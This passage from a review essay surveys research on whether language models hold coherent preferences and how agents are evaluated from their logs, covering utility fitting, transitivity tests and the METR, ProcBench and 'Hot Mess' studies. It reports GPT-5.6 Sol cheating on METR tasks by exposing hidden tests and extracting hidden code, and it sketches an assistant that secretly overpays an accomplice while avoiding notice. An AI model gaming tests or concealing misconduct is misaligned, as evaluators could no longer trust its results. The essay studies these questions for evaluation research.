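
The final test used open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted score more than 60 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that "value systems emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense", and that these results suggest "genuine internal utilities". They also use the scores to calculate exchange rates. For each good, such as lives saved in a given country, they fit the curve

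U(N) = a ln N + b

to the scores for different quantities N, then find the quantities of two goods that have equal scores. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

The logarithm makes such a ratio look more extreme than the choices behind it. Suppose a is 0.2 for both countries and the variances of any two outcomes add up to 1. With a tenfold exchange rate, the scores for equal numbers of lives then differ by 0.2 × ln 10, or about 0.46, and the model would choose the Japanese lives only 68 per cent of the time.

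### What one ranking predicts about strength

The strength of a preference is harder to reproduce than its direction. If A beats B 80 per cent of the time and B beats C 70 per cent of the time, a single ranking with equal noise for every option implies that A beats C at least 80 per cent of the time, a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. A is further above C than it is above B, so noise should reverse the order of A and C less often. If A beats C only 60 per cent of the time, the preferences still form no cycle, but they miss the condition by 20 percentage points.

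Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this condition on seven open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks, choosing the funnier joke, the city with more people, the isotope with the longer half-life, or the pedestrian a runaway car should sacrifice. The pedestrians came from the Moral Machine, an earlier online experiment with human volunteers. The researchers gave each model every pair in both orders, under four wordings and with random labels.

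Some shortfalls will appear by chance because each question is asked only a limited number of times. To find out how many to expect, Chawla and colleagues ordered the items by average win rate and fitted a curve relating the gap between two items' averages to the chance that one beats the other. The curve could take any shape that never decreased. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from the curve and compared the average shortfall in the simulations with that in the real answers.

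The real answers had a significantly larger shortfall in nearly every combination of model and task. The difference remained when the researchers analysed each wording and order separately, so it didn't come from pooling different prompts. In one example, the open model GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

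The violations are real but vary greatly in size. With wording and order fixed, the average excess over all sets of three items ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 on city populations to about 9 points for OLMo 3 on the pedestrians. Violations in individual sets can be much larger.

### Consistent rankings that add up to a cycle

Chawla and colleagues think that a model may switch between several rankings, each of which is consistent. The idea comes from the theory of voting. In the eighteenth century the Marquis de Condorcet showed that voters with perfectly transitive preferences can produce a cycle when someone adds up their votes. Suppose that, for each question, a model picks one of three rankings with equal probability:

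| Ranking used | A against B | B against C | C against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A wins | B wins | A wins |
| B, C, A | B wins | B wins | C wins |
| C, A, B | A wins | C wins | C wins |
| Overall | A wins 2 in 3 | B wins 2 in 3 | C wins 2 in 3 |

If a model switches at random between three equally likely rankings, ABC, BCA and CAB, it will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two times in three. These preferences form a cycle even though every answer follows a transitive ranking, and repeating the questions will not remove it. An evaluator could look for the switching by asking all three questions in one conversation. A model that kept the same ranking throughout would never contradict itself, whereas one that picked a new ranking for every question would answer in a cycle a third of the time.

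A mixture can also fail strong stochastic transitivity without producing a cycle. If a model uses the ranking A, B, C 60 per cent of the time and C, A, B the other 40 per cent, A always beats B, and both beat C 60 per cent of the time. The majority choices fit the ranking A, B, C, so a test that counts only majority cycles would miss the failure. Because A always beats B and B usually beats C, strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C every time, not just 60 per cent of the time.

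To look for such mixtures in real answers, Chawla and colleagues fitted a model with up to five rankings:

P(i beats j) = Σ_k π_k [ α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + exp(θ_jk − θ_ik)) ]

Here π_k is the probability of using ranking k, and θ_ik is item i's score in that ranking. The term α_k is the chance that the language model ignores the scores and picks at random, as some do when they don't want to choose. The researchers then calculated an effective number of rankings, which is 1 if a single ranking does all the work and 2 if two rankings share it equally:

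| Model | Pedestrians | Half-lives | Jokes | Populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

*The fitting procedure did not settle properly.

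A model with more rankings has more adjustable numbers, which always makes it easier to fit known answers. Chawla and colleagues therefore removed all the answers for one fifth of the pairs, fitted the model to the rest, and predicted the missing answers, repeating this until they had tested every pair. In most cases the mixture of rankings predicted at least as well as a single ranking, with the biggest gains on half-lives and pedestrians.

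This is good evidence that one ranking with equal noise leaves out something systematic, but weaker evidence that the models contain several rankings. Chawla and colleagues say their method can't distinguish a mixture from noise that affects related items together, and that nobody has checked the fitted rankings against reasoning traces or activations. When they tested the method on artificial data, it recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five, so the values near 5 are doubtful. Gemma 4 needs only one ranking for three of the tasks but violates strong stochastic transitivity in all three, so something other than a mixture must be causing those violations.

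The extra rankings don't always represent values. Denver is third among the 50 cities in two of DeepSeek-R1's fitted rankings and 41st in the most heavily weighted one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, because the model seems to have conflicting information about Denver's size.

Unequal noise is another possible explanation. Chawla and colleagues assume in their test that noise affects every item in the same way, but Mazeika and colleagues let each outcome have its own variance. Suppose A, B and C have average scores of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.5 for A and B and 3 for C. Under Thurstone's formula, A beats B 92 per cent of the time and B beats C 63 per cent of the time, but A beats C only 74 per cent of the time. These choices come from a single ranking, yet A beats C 18 points less often than strong stochastic transitivity requires. The models compared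 with the mixture on prediction all had equal noise, so it is still unclear whether several rankings would predict choices better than a single ranking whose noise varies from item to item.

### Prices that don't add up

A model can also state its judgements in dollars, which are less abstract than scores fitted to choices. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a short description of a traveller's or tenant's preferences. They asked either for the most this person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room or, given two priced offers, how much one price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

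Suppose a model says that a guest would pay up to 300 dollars for a room with a sea view and 220 dollars for one facing the courtyard. If both rooms cost 200 dollars, the sea view is the better offer by 80 dollars. But when asked to compare the two offers directly, the model says that the courtyard room would have to be 50 dollars cheaper to be equally attractive. The answers all favour the sea view, but no pair of dollar values fits all three. The closest fit is 290 and 230 dollars, which misses each answer by 10 dollars.

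Ford and colleagues calculated this leftover error after giving every item whatever value fitted best. They asked each of 300 questions 15 times so that random variation in the answers would mostly cancel out. For five of the models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, they could rule out a single set of values in all nine groups of questions. For Qwen 3.6 27B, they could rule it out in four. The average error was between 1.6 and 6.1 per cent of typical prices for flights and apartments, and between 18.9 and 44.9 per cent for hotels. The hotel questions had a different structure, so the models aren't necessarily worse at judging hotels.

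These errors seldom changed which offer a model favoured. Depending on the model, the two ways of asking produced significantly different price gaps in 42 to 88 per cent of comparisons, but clear preferences for opposite offers in only 2 to 12.5 per cent.

The study assumes a dollar is worth the same to a guest at any price, so someone on a tight budget could break the rule without being confused. It also includes no human answers for comparison, and people are known to state inconsistent prices. Still, if a booking agent relies on such numbers, its recommendation can depend on the form of the question.

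### Sound about money, sensitive to labels

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports both consistency and inconsistency in the same models. Twelve models chose between investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk. Every model favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one worse on both counts. The models' preferences also shifted smoothly as the researchers gradually changed a portfolio.

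Researchers measured transitivity on sets of three portfolios where the model preferred A to B and B to C, or the reverse. The choice between A and C fit that order in 85.7 per cent of cases for Claude 4.5 Haiku, in more than 95 per cent for every other model, and always for four of them. Random choices would fit it 50 per cent of the time. The researchers calculated these figures after averaging out any preference for a label.

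A simple formula captures the trade-off that the models made. With μ for the expected return and σ for the standard deviation, both in per cent, it scores a portfolio as

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where a higher β means more aversion to risk. The estimates of β ran from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. Consider a portfolio that returns 8 per cent with a standard deviation of 10, and another that returns 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 30. At the lower β, the riskier portfolio wins by about 9 to 7.5. At the higher β, the safer one wins by about 6 to 0. Both models would be consistent, but they would invest the same client's money differently.

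The inconsistencies appeared when the researchers changed things that should make no difference. They offered the same portfolio as both A and B, and calculated

label score = 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B))

which is 1 for a model that picks each label equally often. Seven of the twelve models scored below 0.02, so they nearly always picked the same label. With identical portfolios this costs the client nothing.

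Adding a third portfolio with worse return and risk than both of the others had a more troubling effect. Such an option shouldn't change the odds between the original two, a condition called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The study's score for this is 1 when the odds stay the same and 0.5 when they rise or fall by a factor of three. The models' average scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.920, and half were below 0.55. The added portfolio usually didn't change which of the other two a model preferred, but it did change how strongly the model preferred it. That could change a client's decision when the two were nearly level.

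### Where the results conflict

| Study | What the models judged | Standard of consistency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Which of 500 outcomes they would prefer | Few cycles; one set of scores predicts the winner | Improves with capability |
| Chawla and colleagues | Pedestrians, jokes, cities and isotopes | One ranking with equal noise explains the strength of preferences | Fails in nearly every case |
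| Ford and colleagues | What a described person would pay | One dollar value per item explains both kinds of answer | Fails in most groups of questions |
| *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* | Investment portfolios | Stable order; labels and inferior options make no difference | Order mostly stable, strength not |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from these different standards. Ford and colleagues asked about somebody else's preferences, so their result doesn't contradict a claim about a model's own. Their result also concerns amounts, and a model can rank every pair of hotel rooms consistently even when the dollar differences it gives between them don't add up. The portfolio results are also compatible with low cycle rates, because there too the order of the preferences held up much better than their strength.

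Mazeika and colleagues disagree with Chawla and colleagues about whether one utility function adequately summarises a model's choices. Mazeika and colleagues treat inconsistency as noise that shrinks as models improve. Chawla and colleagues regard it as a pattern that a single function hides, and warn that developers who average over it may mix rankings that different users would endorse.

The data don't yet settle this. The commercial models in Mazeika and colleagues' study were among the most capable of early 2025, while Chawla and colleagues tested only small and medium-sized models, so the violations might fade in larger ones. A test would need to run the same 500 outcomes on large models, score the predicted strength of each preference as well as its direction, and compare a single ranking with unequal noise against a mixture.

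For now, claims that depend only on the order of a model's preferences are safer than claims about their strength. Exchange rates between lives are claims about strength. Mazeika and colleagues derived them from choices, so Ford and colleagues' result about stated prices doesn't refute them, but a tenfold ratio is the kind of magnitude that has proved unstable elsewhere.

### From a good fit to a utility function inside

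Thurstone's model describes 500 outcomes with 1,000 numbers, an average and a variance for each. Those numbers couldn't predict a language model's choices on pairs left out of the fitting if it answered every pair according to a separate habit. A good fit on those pairs therefore shows that the answers are connected, and the connection is stronger in more capable models.

A model's choices can fit a single ranking without reflecting a set of values. Gemma 4's answers about city populations also fit a single ranking, in which a higher score means that the model judges a city to be bigger, not that it prefers the city. When asked which outcome it would prefer, a model might likewise estimate which one most people, or a well-behaved assistant, would call better. If its estimates were consistent, its ranking would be too, whether or not those estimates guide anything else it does.

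Mazeika and colleagues found that the scores of different models become more alike as the models become more capable, as we would expect if they all learned the same public opinion from similar text. The researchers suspect that shared training data causes this, but they argue that the scores have far more structure than a simple bias and allow a model to pursue the outcomes it ranks highly.

The results on gambles don't separate the two explanations very well. Someone who is good at judging what other people want will also know that people prefer a 70 per cent chance of a good ending to a 20 per cent chance. The questions without a menu are more relevant, because a model could have ranked one painting highest and named another when asked freely. But the answers are still only statements, and even the largest models' answers often differed from their highest-scoring option. It is a separate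 question whether a model works harder for outcomes it scores highly, or whether a probe can find the scores in its activations.

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change the scores. They simulated a citizens' assembly by having a language model play people with profiles from US census data, then trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the assembly's choices. Its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. In questions without a menu, it named its highest-scoring option 36.6 per cent of the time before training and 30.0 per cent after. We might expect a larger drop if the training had changed only the one-letter answers, so this is some evidence that both kinds of answer have a common source. The evidence is weak because the model's ranking already agreed with the assembly's on most choices, and the model seldom named its top option even before training.

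An office assistant that works through a checklist would produce a perfect fit without ever computing a total, and so would a table of ready-made answers. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note that researchers who infer human preferences from behaviour can't exclude, on that evidence alone, that a person is trying to satisfy the opposite preferences as little as possible, because the choices would be the same. We normally dismiss this possibility because we know something about people. An evaluator would need comparable knowledge of how a language model works to dismiss similar explanations of the model's choices.

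### Does a capable system have to be coherent?

Some researchers expect capable AI systems to end up with a single utility function, whatever today's tests find. They argue mainly that others can exploit inconsistent preferences. A buyer who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with the original item and less money. They think a sufficiently intelligent system would remove such weaknesses until it behaved as if it maximised expected utility.

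Following the philosopher Elliott Thornley, Tan and colleagues reply that this argument doesn't establish completeness. Suppose an assistant can't rank a new sofa against a staff training course, but prefers the sofa to the same sofa with a scratch. It might swap the sofa for the course and then the course for the scratched sofa, and finish with something worse than it started with. But it can avoid such trades by refusing any offer that is worse than something it has already given up, even though no single utility function represents its preferences.

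Repeating the same forced choice can't show whether an assistant is indifferent between two options or unable to rank them. If its answers split evenly between a sofa and a course, the fitted scores will show indifference in either case. To distinguish the two, the evaluator could add a free cushion to the sofa. An indifferent assistant should then choose the sofa every time, or at least more often, while one that can't rank the options may keep splitting its answers.

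Computational limits are another reason to doubt that capable systems must become coherent. Tan and colleagues cite a proof that, for many utility functions, no efficient procedure can make choices that satisfy all the axioms of rational choice. A system with limited computing power might do better with rules of thumb that occasionally conflict.

They also argue that coherence alone is little help in predicting what a system will do. If any utility function is allowed, even a machine that does nothing counts as a maximiser, because we can assign the highest utility to doing nothing. This is a strong objection to predictions based only on the claim that a system maximises some utility function. It is weaker against Mazeika and colleagues' experiment, which fixed the outcomes in advance and could have failed, as it partly did with the smaller models. But the experiment's utility scores cover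 descriptions of 500 outcomes, and predicting how a model will act on a real task takes further assumptions about how it uses those scores.

Tan and colleagues would prefer to build systems that are coherent only locally, as tools are. The assistant that is thrifty as a treasurer and lavish as a host could be consistent in each role without having a utility function that covers both. They think such systems would be safer, because many maximisers with a single, unlimited goal would have reason to seek power and resist being switched off. To test whether an assistant is coherent only locally, an evaluator would have to give it the same pairs of options in both roles.

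## Tests of the steps an AI system takes

Most of the choice experiments ended in a one-letter answer. A model that carries out a long task leaves far more evidence, because the software around it can log every file it opens, every command it runs and every message it writes. Developers call the model together with this software an agent. The log lets an evaluator check how the agent reached its result, which an outcome score may not show.

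### One set of runs, three scores

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR summarises a model's ability as a "50 per cent time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR estimated Sol's time horizon by giving it more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

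Sol cheated in some of its runs, which for METR means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. For example, Sol put code in its intermediate submissions that exposed information about the hidden tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate of Sol's time horizon depended on how METR counted those runs:

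| Runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

A model's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten very long tasks. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the evaluator leaves those runs out, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. If the model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, these tasks are beyond the horizon under the first rule, exactly at it under the second and well within it under the third.

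METR considers none of its three estimates robust. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the estimate of 270 hours is far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. Counting cheating as failure may understate a model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task honestly. METR also believes that the prompt and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed trait of the model.

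OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says this didn't change its conclusions. Whichever estimate is right, an answer obtained by cheating and a legitimate one can both pass the final check, so an evaluator needs the record of the run to tell them apart.

### Scoring the log

An agent can also reach the right result honestly but badly, for example by running the same search twelve times. *ProcBench* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2026) scores agents' logs for such faults. It compares eleven combinations of model and agent software on 200 cases from three existing benchmarks for coding agents.

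Log formats differ between agents, so the researchers first convert each log into a list of events. Each event has seven entries: its type, its text, the tool that the agent called, what the tool returned, any visible effect outside the agent, the state of the model's context, and the earlier step or other agent that it depended on. Detectors then search the list for eleven kinds of defect. Some apparent defects are exempt. For example, running the same test twice is sensible if the agent has edited the code in between.

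Two people also annotated each of the 200 logs, and a third settled their disagreements. The table gives the detectors' F1 scores, which combine the share of defects they found with the share of their alarms that were correct. It also gives the two annotators' initial agreement. In both columns 1 is perfect, and an agreement of 0 is roughly what chance would produce.

| Category | Defects | Detector F1 | Annotator agreement |
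|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Outdated text that stays in the context; oversized instructions; information that the agent loads and discards too quickly | 0.79–0.85 | 0.64–0.73 |
| Use of tools | Repeated steps; loops of calls; steps whose results go unused; overlong chains | 0.77–0.85 | 0.66–0.77 |
| Workflow | Layers of software that add nothing; components that share too much context | 0.59–0.61 | 0.52–0.55 |
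| Available tools | Inconsistent interfaces; tools that the model seldom finds | 0.53–0.75 | 0.47–0.61 |

The detectors work best on defects that are visible in a few neighbouring steps. People also find it hard to agree on the other defects, so part of the difficulty is in how those defects are defined. He and colleagues also convert each detector's raw score into an estimated probability that the defect is present. With a simple threshold, the average gap between the estimates and the actual frequency of defects was 0.227, and the conversion reduced it to 0.138.

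The summary score combines these findings with a rating of whether a person could follow, interrupt, correct or reverse the agent's work and take back control. The eleven systems rank almost the same on this score as on their outcome scores. In the published figures, only the fifth and sixth systems swap places, and their outcome scores are 0.745 and 0.744. He et al. say the benchmark mainly adds diagnostic detail.

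That detail covers the separate kinds of defect, the quality of the workflow and how well a person could keep control. The benchmark also reports a rate of "fragile successes", which are roughly cases where the agent completes the task through a poor process. The best and worst systems have similar outcome scores, 0.768 and 0.712, but their rates of fragile success are 10.8 and 20.2 per cent. The rate depends on the agent software as well as the model. GPT-5.4 had a rate of 11.7 per cent in Codex CLI and 14.6 per cent in OpenCode.

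He et al. conclude that reliability is a property of the whole agent, not of the model alone. This limits what the scores can show about a network, because some faults, such as oversized instructions and inconsistent tools, are in what developers gave the model to work with.

### From steps to a strategy

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue in *Position* that evaluators should study how AI agents behave as well as how often they succeed. In their example, two people negotiate the same discount for a client, one by finding shared interests and the other by making threats. They use the term "equifinality" for different processes leading to the same result.

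In their formal version, a score doesn't identify a property φ, such as the agent's strategy, if two policies can have the same score but differ in φ. A behavioural test, in their sense, adds a measurement B of the agent's actions that differs whenever φ differs. In one of their examples, two agents fix a bug and pass all the tests, but one writes special cases for the failing inputs while the other repairs the underlying algorithm. Here B might measure the size and structure of the agent's edits.

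Similarly, the office assistant chose Boyle as the printer supplier, and either a checklist or a points total would have led to that choice. Suppose its log shows that it looked up all three prices, dropped Crane for being too expensive, and then looked up delivery times only for Arden and Boyle. This looks like a checklist, because an assistant that calculated every supplier's total would have looked up all nine facts.

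The assistant might have started with prices only because the website lists them first, so the log can still be misleading. The evaluator can check by moving the prices to the end and running the task again. Cherep and colleagues recommend controlled changes of this kind in realistic environments. In earlier work, they intercepted web pages before they reached shopping agents and altered prices, ratings and nudges, which are small cues such as a "best seller" label. The agents were far more sensitive than human shoppers to all of these. In another study, the order in which agents gathered information helped to distinguish those that searched for the best option from those that stopped at an acceptable one. Their payoffs didn't always show this difference.

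The formal definition specifies what a good test must achieve, but finding one may be difficult. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that automated methods for inferring strategies may still be unreliable. The definition also treats φ as a property of the policy. Two systems that would act identically in every situation have the same policy, so no test of this kind can tell them apart, even if their internal workings differ as much as those of the two skull networks.

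### Consistent errors and scattered ones

Repeating a task shows whether an agent fails in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this to ask whether capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting erratically. For a task with a numerical answer, the average squared error splits into two parts:

error = (average answer − target)² + variance of the answers

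The first part is the squared bias. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by error. Suppose the target is 10:

| Answers | Average | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 12 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 or 16, equally often | 12 | 4 | 16 | 20 | 0.8 |

Both systems are wrong by 2 on average. The first makes the same mistake every time, while the second gives answers either 4 above or 4 below their average, so its variance is 16.

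The researchers adapted this formula to each kind of task. For multiple-choice questions they compared probabilities, and for coding tasks they compared which automated tests each attempt passed. They usually ran each model at least 30 times per question. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025.

When the researchers grouped questions by how long the models reasoned about them, incoherence rose with length in every setting. Models also tend to reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers then compared runs on the same question. The longer runs were still substantially more incoherent, though about as accurate. But allowing the models to reason for longer slightly reduced incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be partly a symptom of incoherence, because a run that has gone wrong may take longer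 to finish.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their incoherence fell on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Making the networks larger reduced bias faster than variance, so incoherence rose.

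Averaging several attempts reduces the variance but not the bias. If the system that answers 8 or 16 averages four independent answers, its variance falls from 16 to 4 and its incoherence from 0.8 to 0.5. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern with o4-mini. They point out that an agent acting in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo the first one and try again.

"The Hot Mess of AI" concludes that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a stable but unwanted goal. The paper makes an exception for badly specified training objectives, and warns that bias (consistent error) could dominate there.

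The essay *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that a ratio doesn't show how large the error is. By this definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost perfectly incoherent, and a rock is perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's co-authors, replied that a model with errors that small would put us in a much better position. He also expects simple measurements and their trends to predict the behaviour of very capable systems better than thought experiments do. His first point seems right, but the model is reassuring because its total error is tiny, which the ratio doesn't measure.

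One commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* complained that the technical term "incoherence" has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning. Another, apparently one of the researchers, accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

A scattered outcome can come from a single plan. Suppose an AI office assistant should pay the exact amount of an invoice, but in one run out of ten, chosen at random to avoid notice, it overpays an accomplice by 100 dollars. Its average error is 10 dollars, so its squared bias is 100. Its variance is 900, so its incoherence is 900 / (100 + 900), or 0.9. The essay similarly criticises the paper for nearly assuming away systems that deceive deliberately.

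*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that that paper's experiments don't establish its conclusion, because the results also fit a plausible hypothesis unrelated to the models being tested. Hägele and colleagues mention that random errors accumulate over any long sequence of steps unless something corrects them, which might produce such results. An agent with one fixed goal and an occasional slip would then become more incoherent on longer tasks, and so would an agent that kept switching goals. The measurements are useful for predicting whether a second attempt will fail in the same way, but they don't show which of these two kinds of agent is being tested.

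### Preferences that don't motivate

If the same internal quantity governs a model's choices and its work, the outcomes it prefers in a choice experiment might also affect how well it performs. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this in seven models. They first asked the models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility ranking to the answers, as Mazeika and colleagues had done. The outcomes were either government policies or numbers of lives saved within a particular religion, nationality or animal species. On average, the rankings correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held out from the fitting, and at least 88.9 per cent for every combination of model and outcome type.

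Next, the models wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese texts into English. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Zhou and Ackerman wrote the prompts in pairs that differed only in the promised outcome, which came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one prompt and the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged which of the two resulting entries was better without seeing the promised outcome. They judged every pair in both orders, and the majority decided.

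The entries with the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the 8,400 comparisons, with ties removed and each combination of model, task and type of outcome weighted equally. The 95 per cent interval runs from 48.7 to 53.6, so there may be a small effect or none. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

The obvious worry is that the judges couldn't detect better writing, or that the models couldn't produce it. Zhou and Ackerman ran other comparisons with the same tasks:

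| Difference between the two prompts | Win rate of the first | Reliable improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 combinations |
| Urgent appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | Quality fell overall |

The judges could evidently tell good entries from worse ones, and the models could write better when urged to. Larger differences in utility didn't produce larger differences in quality. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference.

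This is strong evidence that the fitted ranking is not a general source of motivation in these models, but weaker evidence that it has no influence at all. A model might treat the promised funding as part of a fictional exercise and so give it no weight. The harmful outcomes show that a stated consequence can change the quality of the writing, but training against helping harmful causes could explain that without any ranking. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most advanced models because of the cost, and they accept that preferences could guide behaviour in settings they didn't try.

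The result doesn't rule out a unified structure of some other kind. The models might use one quantity to decide how to answer any request, and the fitted utilities might affect that quantity only when the request is to choose. But an evaluator can't assume that a model's consistent answers about outcomes will predict how hard it works for those outcomes.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

The choice experiments that found consistent preferences seldom asked a model to act on its answer. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (August 2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues required 20 models to choose between two tasks and then carry out the one they chose. The researchers call the results revealed preferences because each choice determines what the model has to do next.

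In the first experiment, models chose between a short and a long version of the same task, such as sorting 20 or 40 words alphabetically. Some tasks were tedious, like sorting, and others creative, like writing crossword clues. The models usually avoided the longer version more when the task was tedious, even among tasks that needed similar amounts of text. The difference tended to be greater in more capable models. A simple preference for short answers can't explain this pattern, because it would have applied to crossword clues as well.

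In the second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Of the 200 questions, 180 came from Quora. For the other 20, the researchers let models write freely and then had a language model devise questions that would elicit similar texts. Nearly every model chose these "leisure" questions most, often by a wide margin, and chose requests for product recommendations and ethical judgements least. In a test with a larger set of questions, the models also avoided those to which an honest answer would be unwelcome.

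The reasons for these preferences are less certain. In the larger set, models also preferred well-written questions. A language model had written the leisure questions, so models could have preferred them partly for their style. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that features correlated with their labels could explain the preferences they found.

The third experiment used 180 professional tasks from nine sectors of the economy. Models tended to choose tasks in professional and technical services and avoid those in real estate. Here they only began the work, because the researchers cut off each response after 300 tokens to save money. The models weren't told about this limit before choosing.

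More capable models had fewer cyclic preferences among the Quora questions, as Mazeika and colleagues found for hypothetical outcomes. Part of the improvement came from a weaker tendency to choose an option because it was listed first or second. After the researchers removed the models with the strongest position biases, the correlation between capability and cycles weakened from −0.67 to −0.60 for the Quora questions. For the professional tasks, a weak correlation of −0.25 remained, which could easily be due to chance.

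Wang and colleagues respond that a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict choices. Separating the causes matters more if the aim is to learn about the underlying structure, since a model with one stable ranking of tasks could still produce a cycle if it also tended to pick option A.

These results are compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's. Wang and colleagues measured which task a model chose, and the model then did that task because the prompt told it to. They didn't test whether it did favoured tasks better. An evaluator could connect the two studies by measuring a model's preferences, assigning it tasks at random, and checking whether blind judges rate its work higher on the tasks it favours, after allowing for difficulty.

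It is also unclear what a language model gives up when it chooses a task. A person who chooses to sort 160 words gives up time and may get bored. Wang and colleagues use the number of tokens as a measure of effort and admit that it may not capture whatever exertion is for a model. The study shows stable dispositions to choose certain tasks in response to one kind of prompt. These dispositions are better evidence of how the models will behave when given such choices than the models' opinions of asteroids and kayaks are, but they could come from a single measure of appeal or from separate habits for separate kinds of task.

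### When the log is complete

Suppose an evaluator has logged every step of an AI office assistant's work for a year, including its written reasoning. The assistant has kept the same priorities despite changes in wording, website layout and available tools. The evaluator can reject any hypothesis under which those changes would have affected its behaviour, such as that it buys from whichever supplier is listed first. The log is also a good basis for predicting what the assistant will do in similar conditions.

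The log of the assistant's search for a printer supplier still doesn't establish how the assistant compares its options. The search looked like a checklist, but an assistant could produce exactly the same log by adding up points and stopping once no other supplier can catch the leader. Suppose the price check is worth 4 points, delivery 2 and the third check 1. Crane fails on price and can't catch the other two suppliers, because the remaining checks are worth only 3 points together. Boyle then passes on delivery and Arden doesn't, so Boyle leads by 2 points with 1 left and the search ends. An assistant using a checklist would look up the same facts in the same order and stop at the same place.

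The written reasoning might not show which method the system used, because "Crane is too expensive" is true under either method. The sentence may also leave out part of what led to the decision, and the log doesn't contain the network's activations.

The assistant's consistency may come from outside the network. If the assistant saves a purchasing policy to a file and reads it before every order, its choices could be consistent for as long as the file exists. The evaluator can test this by deleting the file and repeating the orders. If the choices begin to conflict, much of the consistency came from the file. If they don't, the network or some other part of the software must be responsible, and the log alone may not show which.

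A log without misconduct is also ambiguous, because the model may have behaved well or hidden its misbehaviour. METR was reassured that Sol's cheating and concealment were obvious enough for people to notice, since this suggests that people would also notice something worse. If future models showed much less of this behaviour, METR says it could become more concerned, because the models might have learned to evade detection. It adds that a traditional evaluation before release can't determine whether they have.

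## Internal signals behind a model's choices

A complete log can't show whether an AI office assistant works through a checklist or adds up points. Its activations might show this, but the evaluator first has to know how to recognise a signal that drives choices.

### Three tests for an evaluative signal

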